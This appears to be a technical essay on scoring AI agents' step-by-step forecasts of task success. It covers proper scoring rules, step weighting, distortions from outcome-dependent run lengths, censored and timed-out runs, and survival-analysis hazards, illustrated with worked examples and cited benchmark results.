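Suppose a user trusts a run only if its forecast is above some threshold $c$. Her penalty is $c$ if she trusts a run that fails, and $1-c$ if she distrusts a run that succeeds. The integrals in these formulas add up the penalties over all thresholds, giving threshold $c$ the weight $c^{\alpha-1}(1-c)^{\beta-1}$. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, all thresholds count equally and the result is half the Brier score. As both parameters approach 0, the weight concentrates near 0 and 1 and the score approaches the log score, which is why the log score is so sensitive to the difference between 0.99 and 0.9999.

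In their experiments, Raghu and colleagues use an asymmetric member, Beta(2,4), with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 4$. Under their formulas, the penalty is 1/30 for a forecast of 0 on a successful run, but only 1/60 for a forecast of 1 on a failed run. This is the opposite of the effect they describe, which is that setting $\alpha$ below $\beta$ emphasizes confident forecasts of success on runs that fail. The worked example shows the same asymmetry. After a passed test, the overreacting forecaster's 0.9 has an expected penalty only 0.0001 higher than that of the correct 0.7. After a failed test, its 0.1 has an expected penalty 0.0019 higher than that of the correct 0.3, a difference about twenty times as large.

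Beta(2,4) gives most of its weight to low thresholds, where the worse mistake is to abandon a run that would have succeeded. For the engineer from the first section, the worse mistake is to skip her check on a run that fails. She skips it only when the forecast of success is above five in six, so she cares about thresholds near 0.83. Beta(2,4) puts only 0.7% of its weight on thresholds above 0.8, compared with 20% for the Brier score and 26% for Beta(4,2), which swaps the parameters. She should therefore use Beta(4,2) or the Brier score.

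When the evaluator has no particular decision in mind, the Brier score is easier to defend as a headline figure than the log score, because it is finite for every forecast and doesn't depend on how the evaluator handles forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. The log score is a useful second figure because it heavily penalizes confident forecasts that turn out wrong, provided that the evaluator reports how it treats forecasts of 0 and 1.

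### Early steps or late ones

The weights $w_t$ express which parts of a run matter most to the user. Equal weights, $1/T$, treat every step alike. By default, Raghu and colleagues use front-loaded weights that fall in a straight line,

$$w_t = \frac{2(T-t+1)}{T(T+1)},$$

on the grounds that bad forecasts early in a run can influence more of what follows. In a ten-step run, the first five steps get 73% of the weight. They also try a steeper schedule, in which each step counts half as much as the one before, and a reversed one that favors late steps.

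In the worked example, front-loading gives two thirds of the weight to checkpoint 1, where the four forecasters agree, and the gap between the truthful and timid forecasters shrinks from 0.005 to 0.003. The choice of weights can matter more on real runs. For 163 finished runs on WebShop, Raghu and colleagues compared an agent's recalibrated confidence with a constant forecast of the overall success rate. The agent's advantage in log score was 0.008 with the steep front-loaded weights, 0.012 with the straight-line ones, 0.030 with equal weights and 0.048 with late-favoring weights. Since the forecasts were the same in all four cases, these figures suggest that most of the useful information came late. An evaluator who picks the weights after seeing the results can make the agent's advantage look six times as large, so the weights have to be chosen beforehand.

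### Reducing the run to one forecast

A common shortcut is to reduce a run's forecasts to one number, such as the last, the mean or the lowest, and score only that. The Brier score is still proper for that number, but it no longer rewards truthful forecasts at each step of the run.

We can see this in the worked example by adding a boastful forecaster, who says 1 at checkpoint 1 and reports the truth at checkpoint 2. Each column gives the expected Brier score.

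| Forecaster | Both checkpoints scored, then averaged | Last forecast only | Mean forecast only | Lowest forecast only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.230 | 0.210 | 0.220 | 0.230 |
| Timid | 0.235 | 0.220 | 0.233 | 0.235 |
| Overreacting | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.210 | 0.250 |
| Stuck | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Boastful | 0.355 | 0.210 | 0.283 | 0.210 |

If a run is scored on its mean forecast, the overreacting forecaster beats the truthful one. After a passed test, the best single probability is 0.7, but the truthful forecaster's mean is only 0.6 because it includes the earlier forecast of 0.5. The overreacting forecaster's mean is 0.7 because its exaggeration offsets the outdated forecast. Raghu and colleagues use this example in their proof and show that other weighted averages have the same weakness. Even where exaggeration gains nothing, a forecaster can raise one forecast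 and lower another without changing the average.

Scoring only the lowest forecast has a different flaw, which is that it doesn't penalize early overconfidence. The boastful forecaster's early 1 can't lower its minimum, while the truthful forecaster's early 0.5 becomes its minimum whenever the test passes, so the boastful forecaster scores better. Scoring only the last forecast doesn't penalize the truthful forecaster, but it gives both forecasters the same score because it ignores all earlier forecasts.

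These summaries can still be useful for sorting finished runs, though which one sorts best seems to depend on the task. In Raghu and colleagues' data, the last stated confidence had a higher AUROC than the mean on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts (0.75 against 0.72). The mean did better on τ²-bench, the customer service simulation (0.63 against 0.54). But neither summary can show whether the forecast at step 5 was a good basis for acting at that step.

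### When the length of a run depends on its outcome

The theorem requires weights fixed in advance. Evaluators often average over each run's steps, which makes the weight on an early step depend on how long the run lasts. This is a problem if successful and failed runs tend to differ in length.

The following calculation is not in Raghu and colleagues' paper, but it uses their setup. Suppose that a run has a 0.5 chance of success at step 1. If it succeeds, it ends at step 2; if it fails, it goes on until step 10. Averaging over each run's own length gives step 1 a weight of 1/2 in successful runs and 1/10 in failed ones. The expected Brier penalty for a forecast $F$ at step 1 is then

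$$0.5 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(1-F)^2 + 0.5 \cdot \tfrac{1}{10}F^2,$$

which is smallest at $F = 5/6 \approx 0.83$. With the front-loaded weights, step 1 gets 2/3 in a two-step run and 2/11 in a ten-step run, and the best report is 0.79.

The same holds for every strictly proper score, and there is a simple rule for the size of the distortion. Let $a$ be the average weight that step $t$ gets in runs that go on to succeed, and $b$ the average weight in runs that go on to fail. The best report $F^*$ satisfies

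$$\frac{F^*}{1-F^*} = \frac{q_t}{1-q_t}\cdot\frac{a}{b}.$$

In the example, the true odds are 1 to 1 and the weights differ by a factor of five, so the best report has odds of 5 to 1.

This distorts scores even when no forecaster exploits it. Under the length-averaged Brier score, an honest forecast of 0.5 at step 1 contributes an average penalty of 0.075, while an overconfident 0.83 contributes only 0.042. With fixed weights, the overconfident forecast would receive the larger penalty, 0.36 against 0.25. Overconfidence is the usual fault in agents' forecasts, and length-averaging rewards it whenever failed runs last longer than successful ones.

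The effect is minor for the HotpotQA runs in the previous section, which could take at most six steps. Someone who knew only the success rate of 66% would do best to report about 68% at step 1. The effect is much larger on the hardest ALFWorld tasks, where 14% of runs succeeded and the average run took 46 of the 50 available steps. If every failed run used all 50 steps, the successful ones took about 21 on average, and the best report at step 1 would be about 28%, twice the true rate.

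Checkpoints placed at a fraction of the run's realized length have the same flaw in an extreme form. In the example above, the halfway point is step 1 if the run succeeds and step 5 if it fails. A halfway score therefore counts the step-1 forecast only when the run succeeds, so the agent gets the best expected score by reporting 1 at that step.

Raghu and colleagues calculate their default weights from the length of each finished run. In a remark after the proof, they limit the theorem to a fixed horizon and fixed weights, and say that using length-specific weights means applying the theorem separately to the runs of each length. That doesn't help the forecaster at step 1, who can't know how long the run will be. In the example, every two-step run succeeds and every ten-step run fails, so the correct forecast is 1 for the two-step runs and 0 for the ten-step runs, but neither is correct at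 step 1.

To fix this, the evaluator can set the weights by step number and sum over the steps that the run reaches. With a budget of $B$ steps, for example, every step can have a weight of $1/B$, even if the run ends early. Step 1 then has the same weight in successful and failed runs, and the best report is 0.5 again. More generally, a weight may depend on anything in the history at step $t$, such as whether the agent is about to delete a file, as long as it doesn't depend on the forecast or on what happens later.

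Long runs count for more because they have more steps. If failed runs are longer than successful ones, the overall success rate is not the best constant forecast. At each step, a fairer no-skill comparison is the success rate among all runs that reached that step.

#### How forecasting tournaments handle early endings

Human forecasting tournaments ran into this problem years ago, since their forecasters also update their forecasts of one event many times and a question may close early. On Good Judgment Open, a public site for forecasting world events, a forecast stands until the user changes it. According to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in June 2024, it computes a Brier score for each day the user had an active forecast and averages these scores. For the leaderboard, it subtracts the crowd's median score and multiplies the difference by the share of possible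 days on which the user was active. A question about whether something will happen before a deadline generally closes as soon as it happens, so it can resolve "yes" after two weeks but can resolve "no" only at the deadline.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that this kind of average is improper. Their example is a question with a 10% chance of resolving "yes" after two weeks and a 90% chance of resolving "no" after a year. The forecast with the best expected score for the first two weeks is 74%. The odds rule gives the same answer, since the true odds are 1 to 9 and the first two weeks count 26 times as much if the question closes early. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the flaw and had raised it during the US government tournament in which its method became known, but that the other participants had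 voted not to correct it. The platform that its professional forecasters use has a proper score.

Metaculus, another forecasting site, began averaging scores over time to reward users for being right early and for a long time. Its *New scoring system* (2016) introduced this change and also addressed questions that end early. Under the current rules in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the average runs until the scheduled closing date, and if a question resolves early, the user scores zero for each remaining day. This puzzles people who were right and got few points, but it keeps the weight of each day independent of the outcome. For an agent, the step budget corresponds to the scheduled closing date.

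Averaging over a question's own length is harmless if the forecaster knows the length in advance. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) had AI agents update forecasts of news events daily and showed them every question's resolution date. They scored whichever forecast was current, but averaging over the days each question was open would also have been safe, because the agents already knew how many there would be. The same goes for agent tasks with different budgets, if the forecaster knows the budget.

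Unequal weights can also come from a forecaster who values an early reward more than a late one, as Hoga and Lehmann (2026) show in *Time preference effects in forecasting*. If the payment comes when the event happens, this impatience multiplies the score by a factor that depends on the outcome, so even a strictly proper score stops being proper. They found strong evidence in tournament data that forecasters respond to this incentive. An agent trained on discounted rewards would have the same incentive. In the two-or-ten-step example, if the score arrives at the end of the run and each step of delay reduces its value by 10%, the best report at step 1 is 0.70, even with fixed weights.

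### What recalibration changes on real runs

Raghu and colleagues tested the score on runs by Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. At every step, the model gave its chance of eventual success. They compared this stated confidence with a version recalibrated by Platt scaling and with a constant forecast equal to the overall success rate. For the recalibration, they split the runs into halves and adjusted each half with the curve fitted on the other. The table gives average log scores with front-loaded weights for runs that finished with a known outcome.

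| Benchmark | Runs | Success rate | Stated confidence | Recalibrated | Constant success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 2,229 | 0.842 | −0.569 | −0.425 | −0.436 |
| HotpotQA | 1,529 | 0.583 | −2.642 | −0.677 | −0.679 |
| τ²-bench | 201 | 0.443 | −6.351 | −0.679 | −0.687 |

On τ²-bench, recalibration improved the log score by 5.67 nats (the unit of the log score with natural logarithms), about 43 standard errors. AUROC changed by −0.010, about 0.3 standard errors. It changed only because recalibration used two slightly different curves, since a single increasing curve would have left it unchanged. The forecasts before and after recalibration therefore look equally good by AUROC, although the original ones had a far worse log score than a constant forecast.

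The size of the improvement depends heavily on the limits placed on forecasts. The agent mostly forecast 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00, and the log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of exactly 1 on a failed run. Raghu and colleagues therefore clip every forecast to between 0.000001 and 0.999999, which caps the penalty at 13.8 nats. Metaculus allows only forecasts between 0.001 and 0.999, which caps it at 6.9 nats. If the agent's other forecasts on failed runs were around 0.90 to 0.95, its forecasts of 1 on failed runs must have carried roughly 43% of the total weight. With the Metaculus limits, the improvement would then have been about 2.7 nats instead of 5.67.

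The Brier score, which needs no clipping, also improved, from 0.543 to 0.243, so the direction of the result is not in doubt. The constant forecast scores 0.247. Under Beta(2,4), the agent's original forecasts score only 22% worse than the constant forecast, because that rule penalizes false confidence in success so lightly.

Most of the improvement required no knowledge of which runs succeeded. A constant forecast of 0.6 would have scored −0.74, within 0.06 of the recalibrated forecasts' score. In a second test, Raghu and colleagues applied several transformations to the forecasts, one of which squeezed them into the range from 0.4 to 0.6 without using any outcomes. The transformations preserved the ranking of the runs, so AUROC stayed the same, but the log score varied by 5.7 nats.

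Recalibration lowered stated confidences of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 on τ²-bench to 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47. The recalibrated forecasts beat the constant forecast by only 0.008 nats, which could easily be chance because the 201 runs cover just 90 tasks. The agent's confidence did somewhat better on StrategyQA, with an advantage of 0.011 nats and an AUROC of 0.70. On HotpotQA the advantage was 0.002 nats, excluding another 458 runs that reached the seven-step limit before they had an outcome.

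## Runs that stop before the outcome is known, and survival analysis

The apparent success rate depends heavily on how one counts the 458 HotpotQA runs that reached the seven-step limit. Raghu and colleagues report that 58% of the runs that finished were successful. Counting the runs at the limit as failures lowers the rate to 45%. They also resumed a sample of those runs, and on average 24% of the continuations succeeded, so the rate would have been about 50% if every run had continued. An agent that gives itself a 50% chance at the first step is underconfident if the true rate is taken to be 58%, overconfident if it is 45%, and about right if it is 50%.

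### Is running out of steps a failure?

The evaluator must first decide whether the step budget is part of the task. If the agent will face the same limit in use, running out of steps counts as failure, so $Y$ is 0 and no outcome is missing. If something outside the task ended the run, such as a server outage or the evaluator's decision to save money, the run might still have succeeded. Statisticians call such a run *censored* because it stopped before its outcome was known.

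Published studies make this choice differently, even for similar stops. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, gave a coding agent 100 steps per task and counted only success within the remaining steps, so a run that reaches the cap without a working patch has failed. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, also counts exhausting the token budget as failure. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, treat such responses as censored. In one of their examples, a small model had to find the least odd prime factor of $2019^8 + 1$. One attempt gave the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens, and another incorrectly gave 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third was still testing 43 when it reached the cap of 4,096 tokens. Zhao's rule would count the third attempt as a failure, while Jiang and colleagues leave its outcome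 open.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, even record successful runs as censored. Their agents could, at each of 20 steps, take a small reward, which ended the run, or wait for a larger one at the end. The event they study is taking the small reward, so a run that reaches step 20 without taking it is censored. This coding is fine for estimating when agents take the small reward, but anyone who copied it to score forecasts of success would discard the 82% of runs that earned the larger one.

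For running forecasts, the budget should normally be part of the task, since the true success probability depends on the number of steps left. The evaluator has to tell the forecaster the limit and should report timeouts separately from wrong answers. A model that gets 60 questions right and 5 wrong, and leaves 35 unfinished, has an accuracy of 92% on finished answers and a success rate of 60%. Reporting timeouts separately matters most for strong models. Jiang and colleagues compared ten model configurations on competition mathematics and found that the weaker ones failed mostly by giving wrong answers, while most of the stronger ones failed more often by running out of tokens.

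### Scoring an unfinished run

If a run really is censored, the evaluator can still score the forecasts made before it stopped. Suppose that it stopped at step $Z$, where its true success probability was $q_Z$. The exact censored score of Raghu and colleagues gives each forecast a mixture of the two scores it could have received:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{Z} w_t\left[q_Z\,S(F_t,1) + (1-q_Z)\,S(F_t,0)\right].$$

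If 30% of continuations from the stopping point would succeed, each forecast's score is 30% of what it would get if the run succeeded plus 70% of what it would get if the run failed. Forecasts from finished runs get their ordinary score.

This keeps the score proper because of the martingale property: at step $t$, the average of $q_Z$ over everything that might happen before the stop is $q_t$. The expected score for these forecasts is therefore the same as if every run had finished. The score can't measure forecasts that the agent would have made after the stop.

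Nobody observes $q_Z$, but an evaluator can estimate it by resuming the run several times or by fitting a model to other runs with known outcomes. The estimate must not come from the forecaster being evaluated. If the evaluator used the agent's last forecast as $q_Z$, an agent that always forecast 1 would get a perfect score on every unfinished run.

When no estimate is available, Raghu and colleagues use a simple form that sets $q_Z$ to 0, which counts every unfinished run as a failure. This form is strictly proper for the probability that the run *finishes before the stop and succeeds*, so the best forecast is lower than the probability of eventual success whenever some unfinished runs would have succeeded.

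To see the effect, suppose a server outage ends half of the runs, chosen at random, just after checkpoint 2. The table gives expected Brier scores at that checkpoint for the four forecasters from the worked example and for a fifth that halves the truthful forecasts, reporting 0.35 after a passed test and 0.15 after a failed one.

| Forecaster | Exact form | Simple form |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.21 | 0.25 |
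| Timid | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Overreacting | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Stuck | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Halved | 0.28 | 0.18 |

The exact form gives the same scores as before the outage. Under the simple form, the truthful forecaster scores the same as the stuck one and worse than the timid one. The halved forecasts score worst under the exact form but get the best possible score under the simple form, because half of the runs never finish and the halved forecasts are therefore correct forecasts of both finishing and succeeding.

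If the budget is part of the task, however, the agent should forecast whether it will succeed within that budget. The simple form is then the ordinary score with $Y = 0$ for timeouts. If the evaluator instead wants to know about success without the limit, the simple form is only an approximation.

### Unfinished runs on WebShop and HotpotQA

Raghu and colleagues applied the simple form to WebShop, a simulated online shop, with a limit of 30 steps. They excluded 192 of the 500 runs because the agent's output was malformed. Of the rest, 163 finished and 145 reached the limit without finishing. The agent's recalibrated confidence had an average log score of −0.816 on the finished runs alone and −0.657 with the unfinished runs included, a difference of 0.159 nats (95% interval 0.133 to 0.188).

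Most of the agent's forecasts were low, so counting the unfinished runs as failures raised its score. The higher score doesn't mean that the forecasts were better than they had seemed. By these figures, the 145 unfinished runs averaged about −0.48, the score for a forecast of 0.38 when a run fails. One of the other signals, based on the probabilities of the agent's output tokens, gave forecasts above 0.5 on average, and including the unfinished runs lowered its score by 2.07 nats. If a quarter of the unfinished runs would have succeeded, and the agent's forecasts were all near 0.38, its score would have risen by about 0.10 instead of 0.159.

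The score on finished runs is strange in itself, because a constant forecast of 0.5 would have scored −0.693. The recalibrated forecasts were evidently far too low for runs that finished. The recalibration may have also counted unfinished runs as failures, which would have fitted the forecasts to the probability that a run both finishes and succeeds.

On finished runs, the agent's recalibrated confidence scored slightly better than a constant forecast. Including the unfinished runs shrank this advantage under every weighting of the steps and turned it into a disadvantage under the steepest front-loaded weights. The agent's confidence hardly reflected whether it was making progress. Unfinished runs lasted 30 steps and finished ones 9.9 on average, but mean confidence in the two groups differed by only 0.007.

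Raghu and colleagues compared the simple form with the exact one on HotpotQA by continuing 100 runs that had reached the limit, up to ten times each. This gave usable estimates of $q_Z$ for 87 of the runs. In 68% of these, no continuation succeeded, but in 23%, more than half did. For recalibrated confidence, the average log score was −0.574 with the exact form and −0.469 with the simple form. For raw stated confidence, the order was reversed, with −1.287 for the exact form and −1.925 for the simple one. Raghu and colleagues call the simple form pessimistic. That describes its assumption about the runs but not the resulting scores, because the simple form raises the scores of forecasts below 0.5 and lowers those of forecasts above 0.5.

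### Stops that depend on how the run is going

The exact score requires two assumptions about how runs are stopped. First, for a given task, the stopping time does not depend on how long the run would have needed to finish. Second, the fact that the run stopped adds no information about whether it would have succeeded beyond what its history up to that point provides. A fixed step limit plausibly meets both assumptions.

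Runs that stop because of malformed output don't meet the assumption that stopping is unrelated to the outcome, because an agent that can't produce a valid command is probably also struggling with the task. Raghu and colleagues therefore exclude these 192 runs. Treating them as censored would have raised the average score by about another 0.04 nats. But excluding them leaves out 38% of all runs, and these are probably not typical. If malformed output would also leave users with nothing, it seems better to count these runs as failures, which makes their outcomes known.

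Monitors that end runs early cause a related problem. *AgentStop* (2026) describes one for agents that run on laptops, where a failed coding run can use as much as 3% of the battery. Such a monitor is worth having only if most of the runs it stops would have failed, and in that case the runs that finish are unusually good.

In the worked example, suppose a monitor stops 80% of the runs that fail the interim test. Of 100 runs, 50 pass the test, and 35 of these succeed. The other 50 fail, the monitor stops 40 of them, and 3 of the remaining 10 succeed. In total, 38 of the 60 finished runs succeed, or 63%, so a correct forecast of 0.5 at checkpoint 1 looks 13 points too low.

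*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this by giving each finished run a weight of one divided by its chance of not being stopped by the monitor. The 10 runs that failed the test and continued each had a one-in-five chance, so each gets a weight of 5. Together they count as 50 runs with 15 successes, and the overall success rate returns to 50 out of 100. Raghu and colleagues name this method as a remedy for such stops but don't apply it.

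Weighting works only if the weights are right and every kind of run has some chance of continuing. If the monitor stopped every run that failed the test, none of those runs would have a known outcome to weight. An evaluator who controls the monitor can avoid this by letting a random fifth of the flagged runs continue, which also makes the weights known exactly. Weighting makes the average noisier, because a few runs with large weights dominate it. It doesn't help with a fixed step limit, because no run continues past the limit.

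If the monitor stops runs based only on the recorded history, another option is to resume the stopped runs. The stop then adds no information to that history, so the second assumption still holds and the exact score can be used with estimates of $q_Z$ from the resumed runs. The stop does add information if a person ended the run because of something the transcript doesn't show.

### Success, failure and timeout as competing events

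Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, and it was developed largely for patients and machines. Its basic quantity is the *hazard*, which for an agent is the chance that a run still going ends at the next step. A run can end in more than one way, so each kind of ending has its own hazard. Success and failure are *competing events*, because whichever comes first rules out the other. A run that reaches step $B$ without either times out.

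Let $h^S_s$ and $h^F_s$ be the hazards of success and failure at step $s$. The probability that a run still going at step $t$ succeeds within the budget is

$$q_t = \sum_{s=t+1}^{B} h^S_s \prod_{u=t+1}^{s-1}\left(1 - h^S_u - h^F_u\right).$$

Each term is the chance that the run keeps going until just before step $s$ and then succeeds. With constant hazards the sum simplifies to

$$q_t = \frac{h^S}{h^S+h^F}\left[1 - (1-h^S-h^F)^{B-t}\right].$$

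Suppose the success hazard is 0.04 per step, the budget is 50 steps and only the deadline can cause failure. The second column of the table gives the correct forecast for a run that is still going. The third column adds a failure hazard of 0.02 per step, and the fourth keeps that failure hazard but removes the deadline.

| Step | Deadline only | Deadline and failure hazard | Failure hazard, no deadline |
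|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| 45 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

In the second column, the forecast falls from 0.87 to 0.18 although nothing has gone wrong. The agent is as likely to succeed at the next step as before, but it has fewer steps left. An agent that judges its chances only by the state of its work will be overconfident late in the run.

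The fall is consistent with the martingale rule. At step 45, the run has a 4% chance of succeeding at the next step, which takes its probability to 1, and a 96% chance of continuing, which takes it to 0.15. The weighted average is 0.18, as the rule requires. The probability declines steadily only among the runs still going, because the successful ones have left that group.

The last two columns show how much the treatment of the limit matters. At step 45, the chance of succeeding within the budget is 0.18, while the chance of succeeding eventually is 0.67. Even perfect forecasts of one will look badly wrong if they are scored against the other.

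The failure hazard also shows why an analyst shouldn't treat failed runs as censored when estimating the chance of success. Doing so assumes that failed runs could still have succeeded later, and it gives a 0.87 chance of success by step 50 when the right answer is 0.64. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) describes a similar mistake in medicine. A cancer therapy that causes more deaths from heart disease can appear to prevent cancer deaths, only because fewer patients live long enough to die of cancer.

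#### Failing soon and failing eventually

Some monitors forecast whether the run will fail within the next $H$ steps. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for several values of $H$. This chance can be very different from the chance of eventual failure. With the same hazards and a 50-step budget, the chance of failing within three steps is 6% at every step up to 46, then jumps to 89% at step 47, when the three-step window reaches the deadline. The chance of eventual failure rises gradually, from 36% at the start to 85% at step 46 and 89% at step 47.

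An evaluator therefore can't subtract a three-step failure risk from 1 and score the result as a running forecast of success. The martingale rule doesn't apply to this risk either, because each step's forecast is about a different event.

### Hazards in real runs

In practice, hazards change over time. Jiang and colleagues fitted success and failure hazards to 140,000 responses, produced by ten model configurations that each answered 1,400 mathematics questions ten times. In every configuration, the hazard of a correct answer rose early and then fell. They measured time in tokens and did not study agents using tools, but the method also applies when time is measured in steps.

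Their model predicts from the question alone, before the response begins. A fitted model like this also gives a forecast for any later point. If $C(t)$ is the predicted chance of a correct answer by point $t$, and $A(t)$ the chance of still being unfinished then, the forecast for a response still going is

$$\frac{C(B) - C(t)}{A(t)}.$$

This uses only the fact that the model is still writing and ignores what it has written. It is a good minimum standard for a monitor that reads the whole history, since a monitor that can't beat it gains nothing from the content of the run.

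Jiang and colleagues scored their predictions with a Brier score averaged over all budgets up to the cap. On new questions, the full model scored 0.0910. The score worsened to 0.0939 without changes in the hazard over time, and to 0.0973 without information about the question. Letting the hazard change over time improved the predictions, but information about the question improved them more.

#### Why hazards seem to fall

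A falling hazard can mean that each run gets stuck, or only that easy tasks finish first. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant success hazard of 0.10 per step and the other half a constant 0.02. The average hazard starts at 0.06. After 25 steps it has fallen to 0.029 because most of the remaining runs are on hard tasks, although no run's own hazard has changed.

Coding agents show signs of this mixture. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared two agents on two benchmarks and found that failed runs were 13% to 83% longer than successful ones. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) also found that failed runs were longer across tasks, but when different agents worked on the same task, the successful ones took more steps, averaging 44.0 against 39.6 for those that failed. A long run therefore seems to be partly a sign of a hard task. The comparison within a task is also hard to interpret,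 because better agents may work for longer.

Whether restarting a run helps depends on whether its success hazard has fallen, and why. With a constant hazard, a run at step 25 of 50 has the same chance of success as a fresh start with the remaining 25 steps, so restarting gains nothing. If the hazard has fallen because this run is stuck, a fresh start is better. If it seems to have fallen only because the task is hard, a fresh start will face the same hard task. Shen and colleagues included a control that continues runs from the same points with the full step budget restored, to separate the effect of a bad position from that of having too few steps left.

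#### The argument over task length

The best-known hazard model of AI agents measures time differently, in the minutes a human would need to do the task. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how an agent's success rate falls as this human time increases. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant chance of failure per human-minute fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling a task's length squares the success rate. The model predicts 80% success on tasks about 0.32 times as long as the half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated 15 minutes for 80% success and 59 minutes for 50%, a ratio of 0.25.

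In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, in response to an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves, in which the hazard is proportional to $t^{k-1}$. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$ and falls over time if $k$ is smaller. Hamilton estimated $k$ to be about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With $k = 0.6$, the hazard falls by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles.

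Zhao objects that curves of this kind can't show how the hazard changes within a task. Tasks differ in difficulty, and mixing them makes the hazard appear to fall. Ord had already raised this possibility in a footnote. Zhao proves that, if tasks differ in difficulty by a constant factor, a fitted $k$ of 0.6 is compatible with any true value of 0.6 or more, including values above 1, where the hazard rises.

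Repeated runs of the same task can narrow this down. An agent that succeeds on half of all tasks of some length might have an even chance on each one, so that two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time. It might instead always solve half of the tasks and never the rest, so that both runs would succeed 50% of the time. Zhao describes an anonymous paper that used METR's repeated runs to correct for differences in difficulty and found values of $k$ above 1, the opposite of Hamilton's conclusion.

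Even this correction assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a comparable one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, and in 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48. In three further experiments, one of them with a second model, the models also did worse on the same steps when the task was longer. Most of the effect for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Within its 48-step chains, errors also accumulated faster in the second half than in the first.

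Runs went off track earlier in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), where coding agents build on their own code through a series of steps. For every model, the share of runs still on track dropped most sharply between the first and second fifths of the task. Agents passed 70% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14% of those that followed a failed one. Part of that gap could again reflect a mixture of easy and hard tasks, but both studies give a reason not to derive a running forecast from a task-length curve. To measure how the hazard changes during a run, an evaluator needs outcomes recorded within runs, preferably with several runs per task.

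### Scoring among the runs still going

A hazard can also depend on what has happened in the run. Bogdanov and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for the chance of giving in at each step, with a separate baseline for every step and terms for the model and the experimental condition. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) fitted several kinds of survival model to conversations under adversarial pressure, using measures of drift that change with every turn. Models like these estimate the risk at the next step directly, but to forecast the final outcome, the evaluator also has to predict how the changing measures will develop.

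*Landmarking* avoids that problem. The evaluator picks a few fixed steps, such as 10, 25 and 40. At each landmark, the evaluator uses the runs still going to fit a model that predicts the final outcome from what is known at that step, then scores the model on other runs that reached the same landmark. Medical researchers use the same restriction when they update a patient's risk over time. For example, *The use of repeated blood pressure measures for cardiovascular risk prediction* describes a ranking measure that includes only people still at risk when the prediction period begins.

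In the example with both hazards and a deadline, 213 of 1,000 runs are still going at step 25, and 112 of them will succeed. The no-skill forecast at that landmark is therefore 0.52, down from 0.64 at the start. A monitor must get a lower Brier score than a constant forecast of 0.52 to show that it uses information from the run beyond its length. Late landmarks can have very few runs, so it may be better to fit one model to all the landmarks, with the step number as an input.

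If the budget is part of the task, every run at a landmark has a known outcome, and the ordinary Brier score and AUROC are enough. Survival analysis adds versions of these scores for events within a time window. A *time-dependent AUROC* measures how often, at one landmark, a run that fails within the next $H$ steps has a higher predicted risk than one that doesn't. *Joint models in big data* defines a similar measure for medical diagnoses, comparing patients diagnosed within a certain period with patients who remain undiagnosed.

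The *weighted Brier score* handles censoring before the end of the window. For success by step $h$, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \omega_i\,(F_i - Y_i)^2,$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 if run $i$ has succeeded by step $h$ and 0 otherwise. A run that an outside event stopped before then, with no outcome, gets a weight $\omega_i$ of 0. Every other run gets one divided by its chance of having escaped such a stop until it ended or reached step $h$. Suppose 40 of 100 runs end by step 20, and an outage then stops 30 of the other 60 at random. The 40 early runs have weight 1 and the 30 survivors have weight 2, which restores the original balance of 40 short runs to 60 long ones. Averaging the score over many values of $h$ gives the *integrated Brier score*.

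#### Survival metrics that reward the wrong forecast

The most common measure in survival analysis, the *C-index*, is not proper for this purpose. It measures how often, in pairs of runs, the run with the higher forecast reaches the event first. Suppose one kind of run succeeds at step 5 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never, while another succeeds at step 40 with probability 0.6 and otherwise never. With a budget of 50 steps, an honest ranking puts the slow run higher. But in a pair with one run of each kind, the fast run succeeds first 50% of the time and the slow one 30%. In the other 20%, neither succeeds and the pair doesn't count. The honest ranking is right in only 37.5% of the pairs that count, and the reverse ranking in 62.5%. With AUROC for success by step 50, the honest ranking scores 60% on such pairs and the reverse ranking 40%.

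Raghu and colleagues cite a proof by Blanche and colleagues (2019) that versions of the C-index and some integrated Brier-type scores can fail to be proper. The weighted Brier score can favor a false forecast if its weights are wrong. They will be wrong if outages hit hard tasks more often and the evaluator uses one average chance of escaping an outage for all tasks. Yanagisawa (2023) extended several proper scores to censored data and identified when the weights those scores need are valid.

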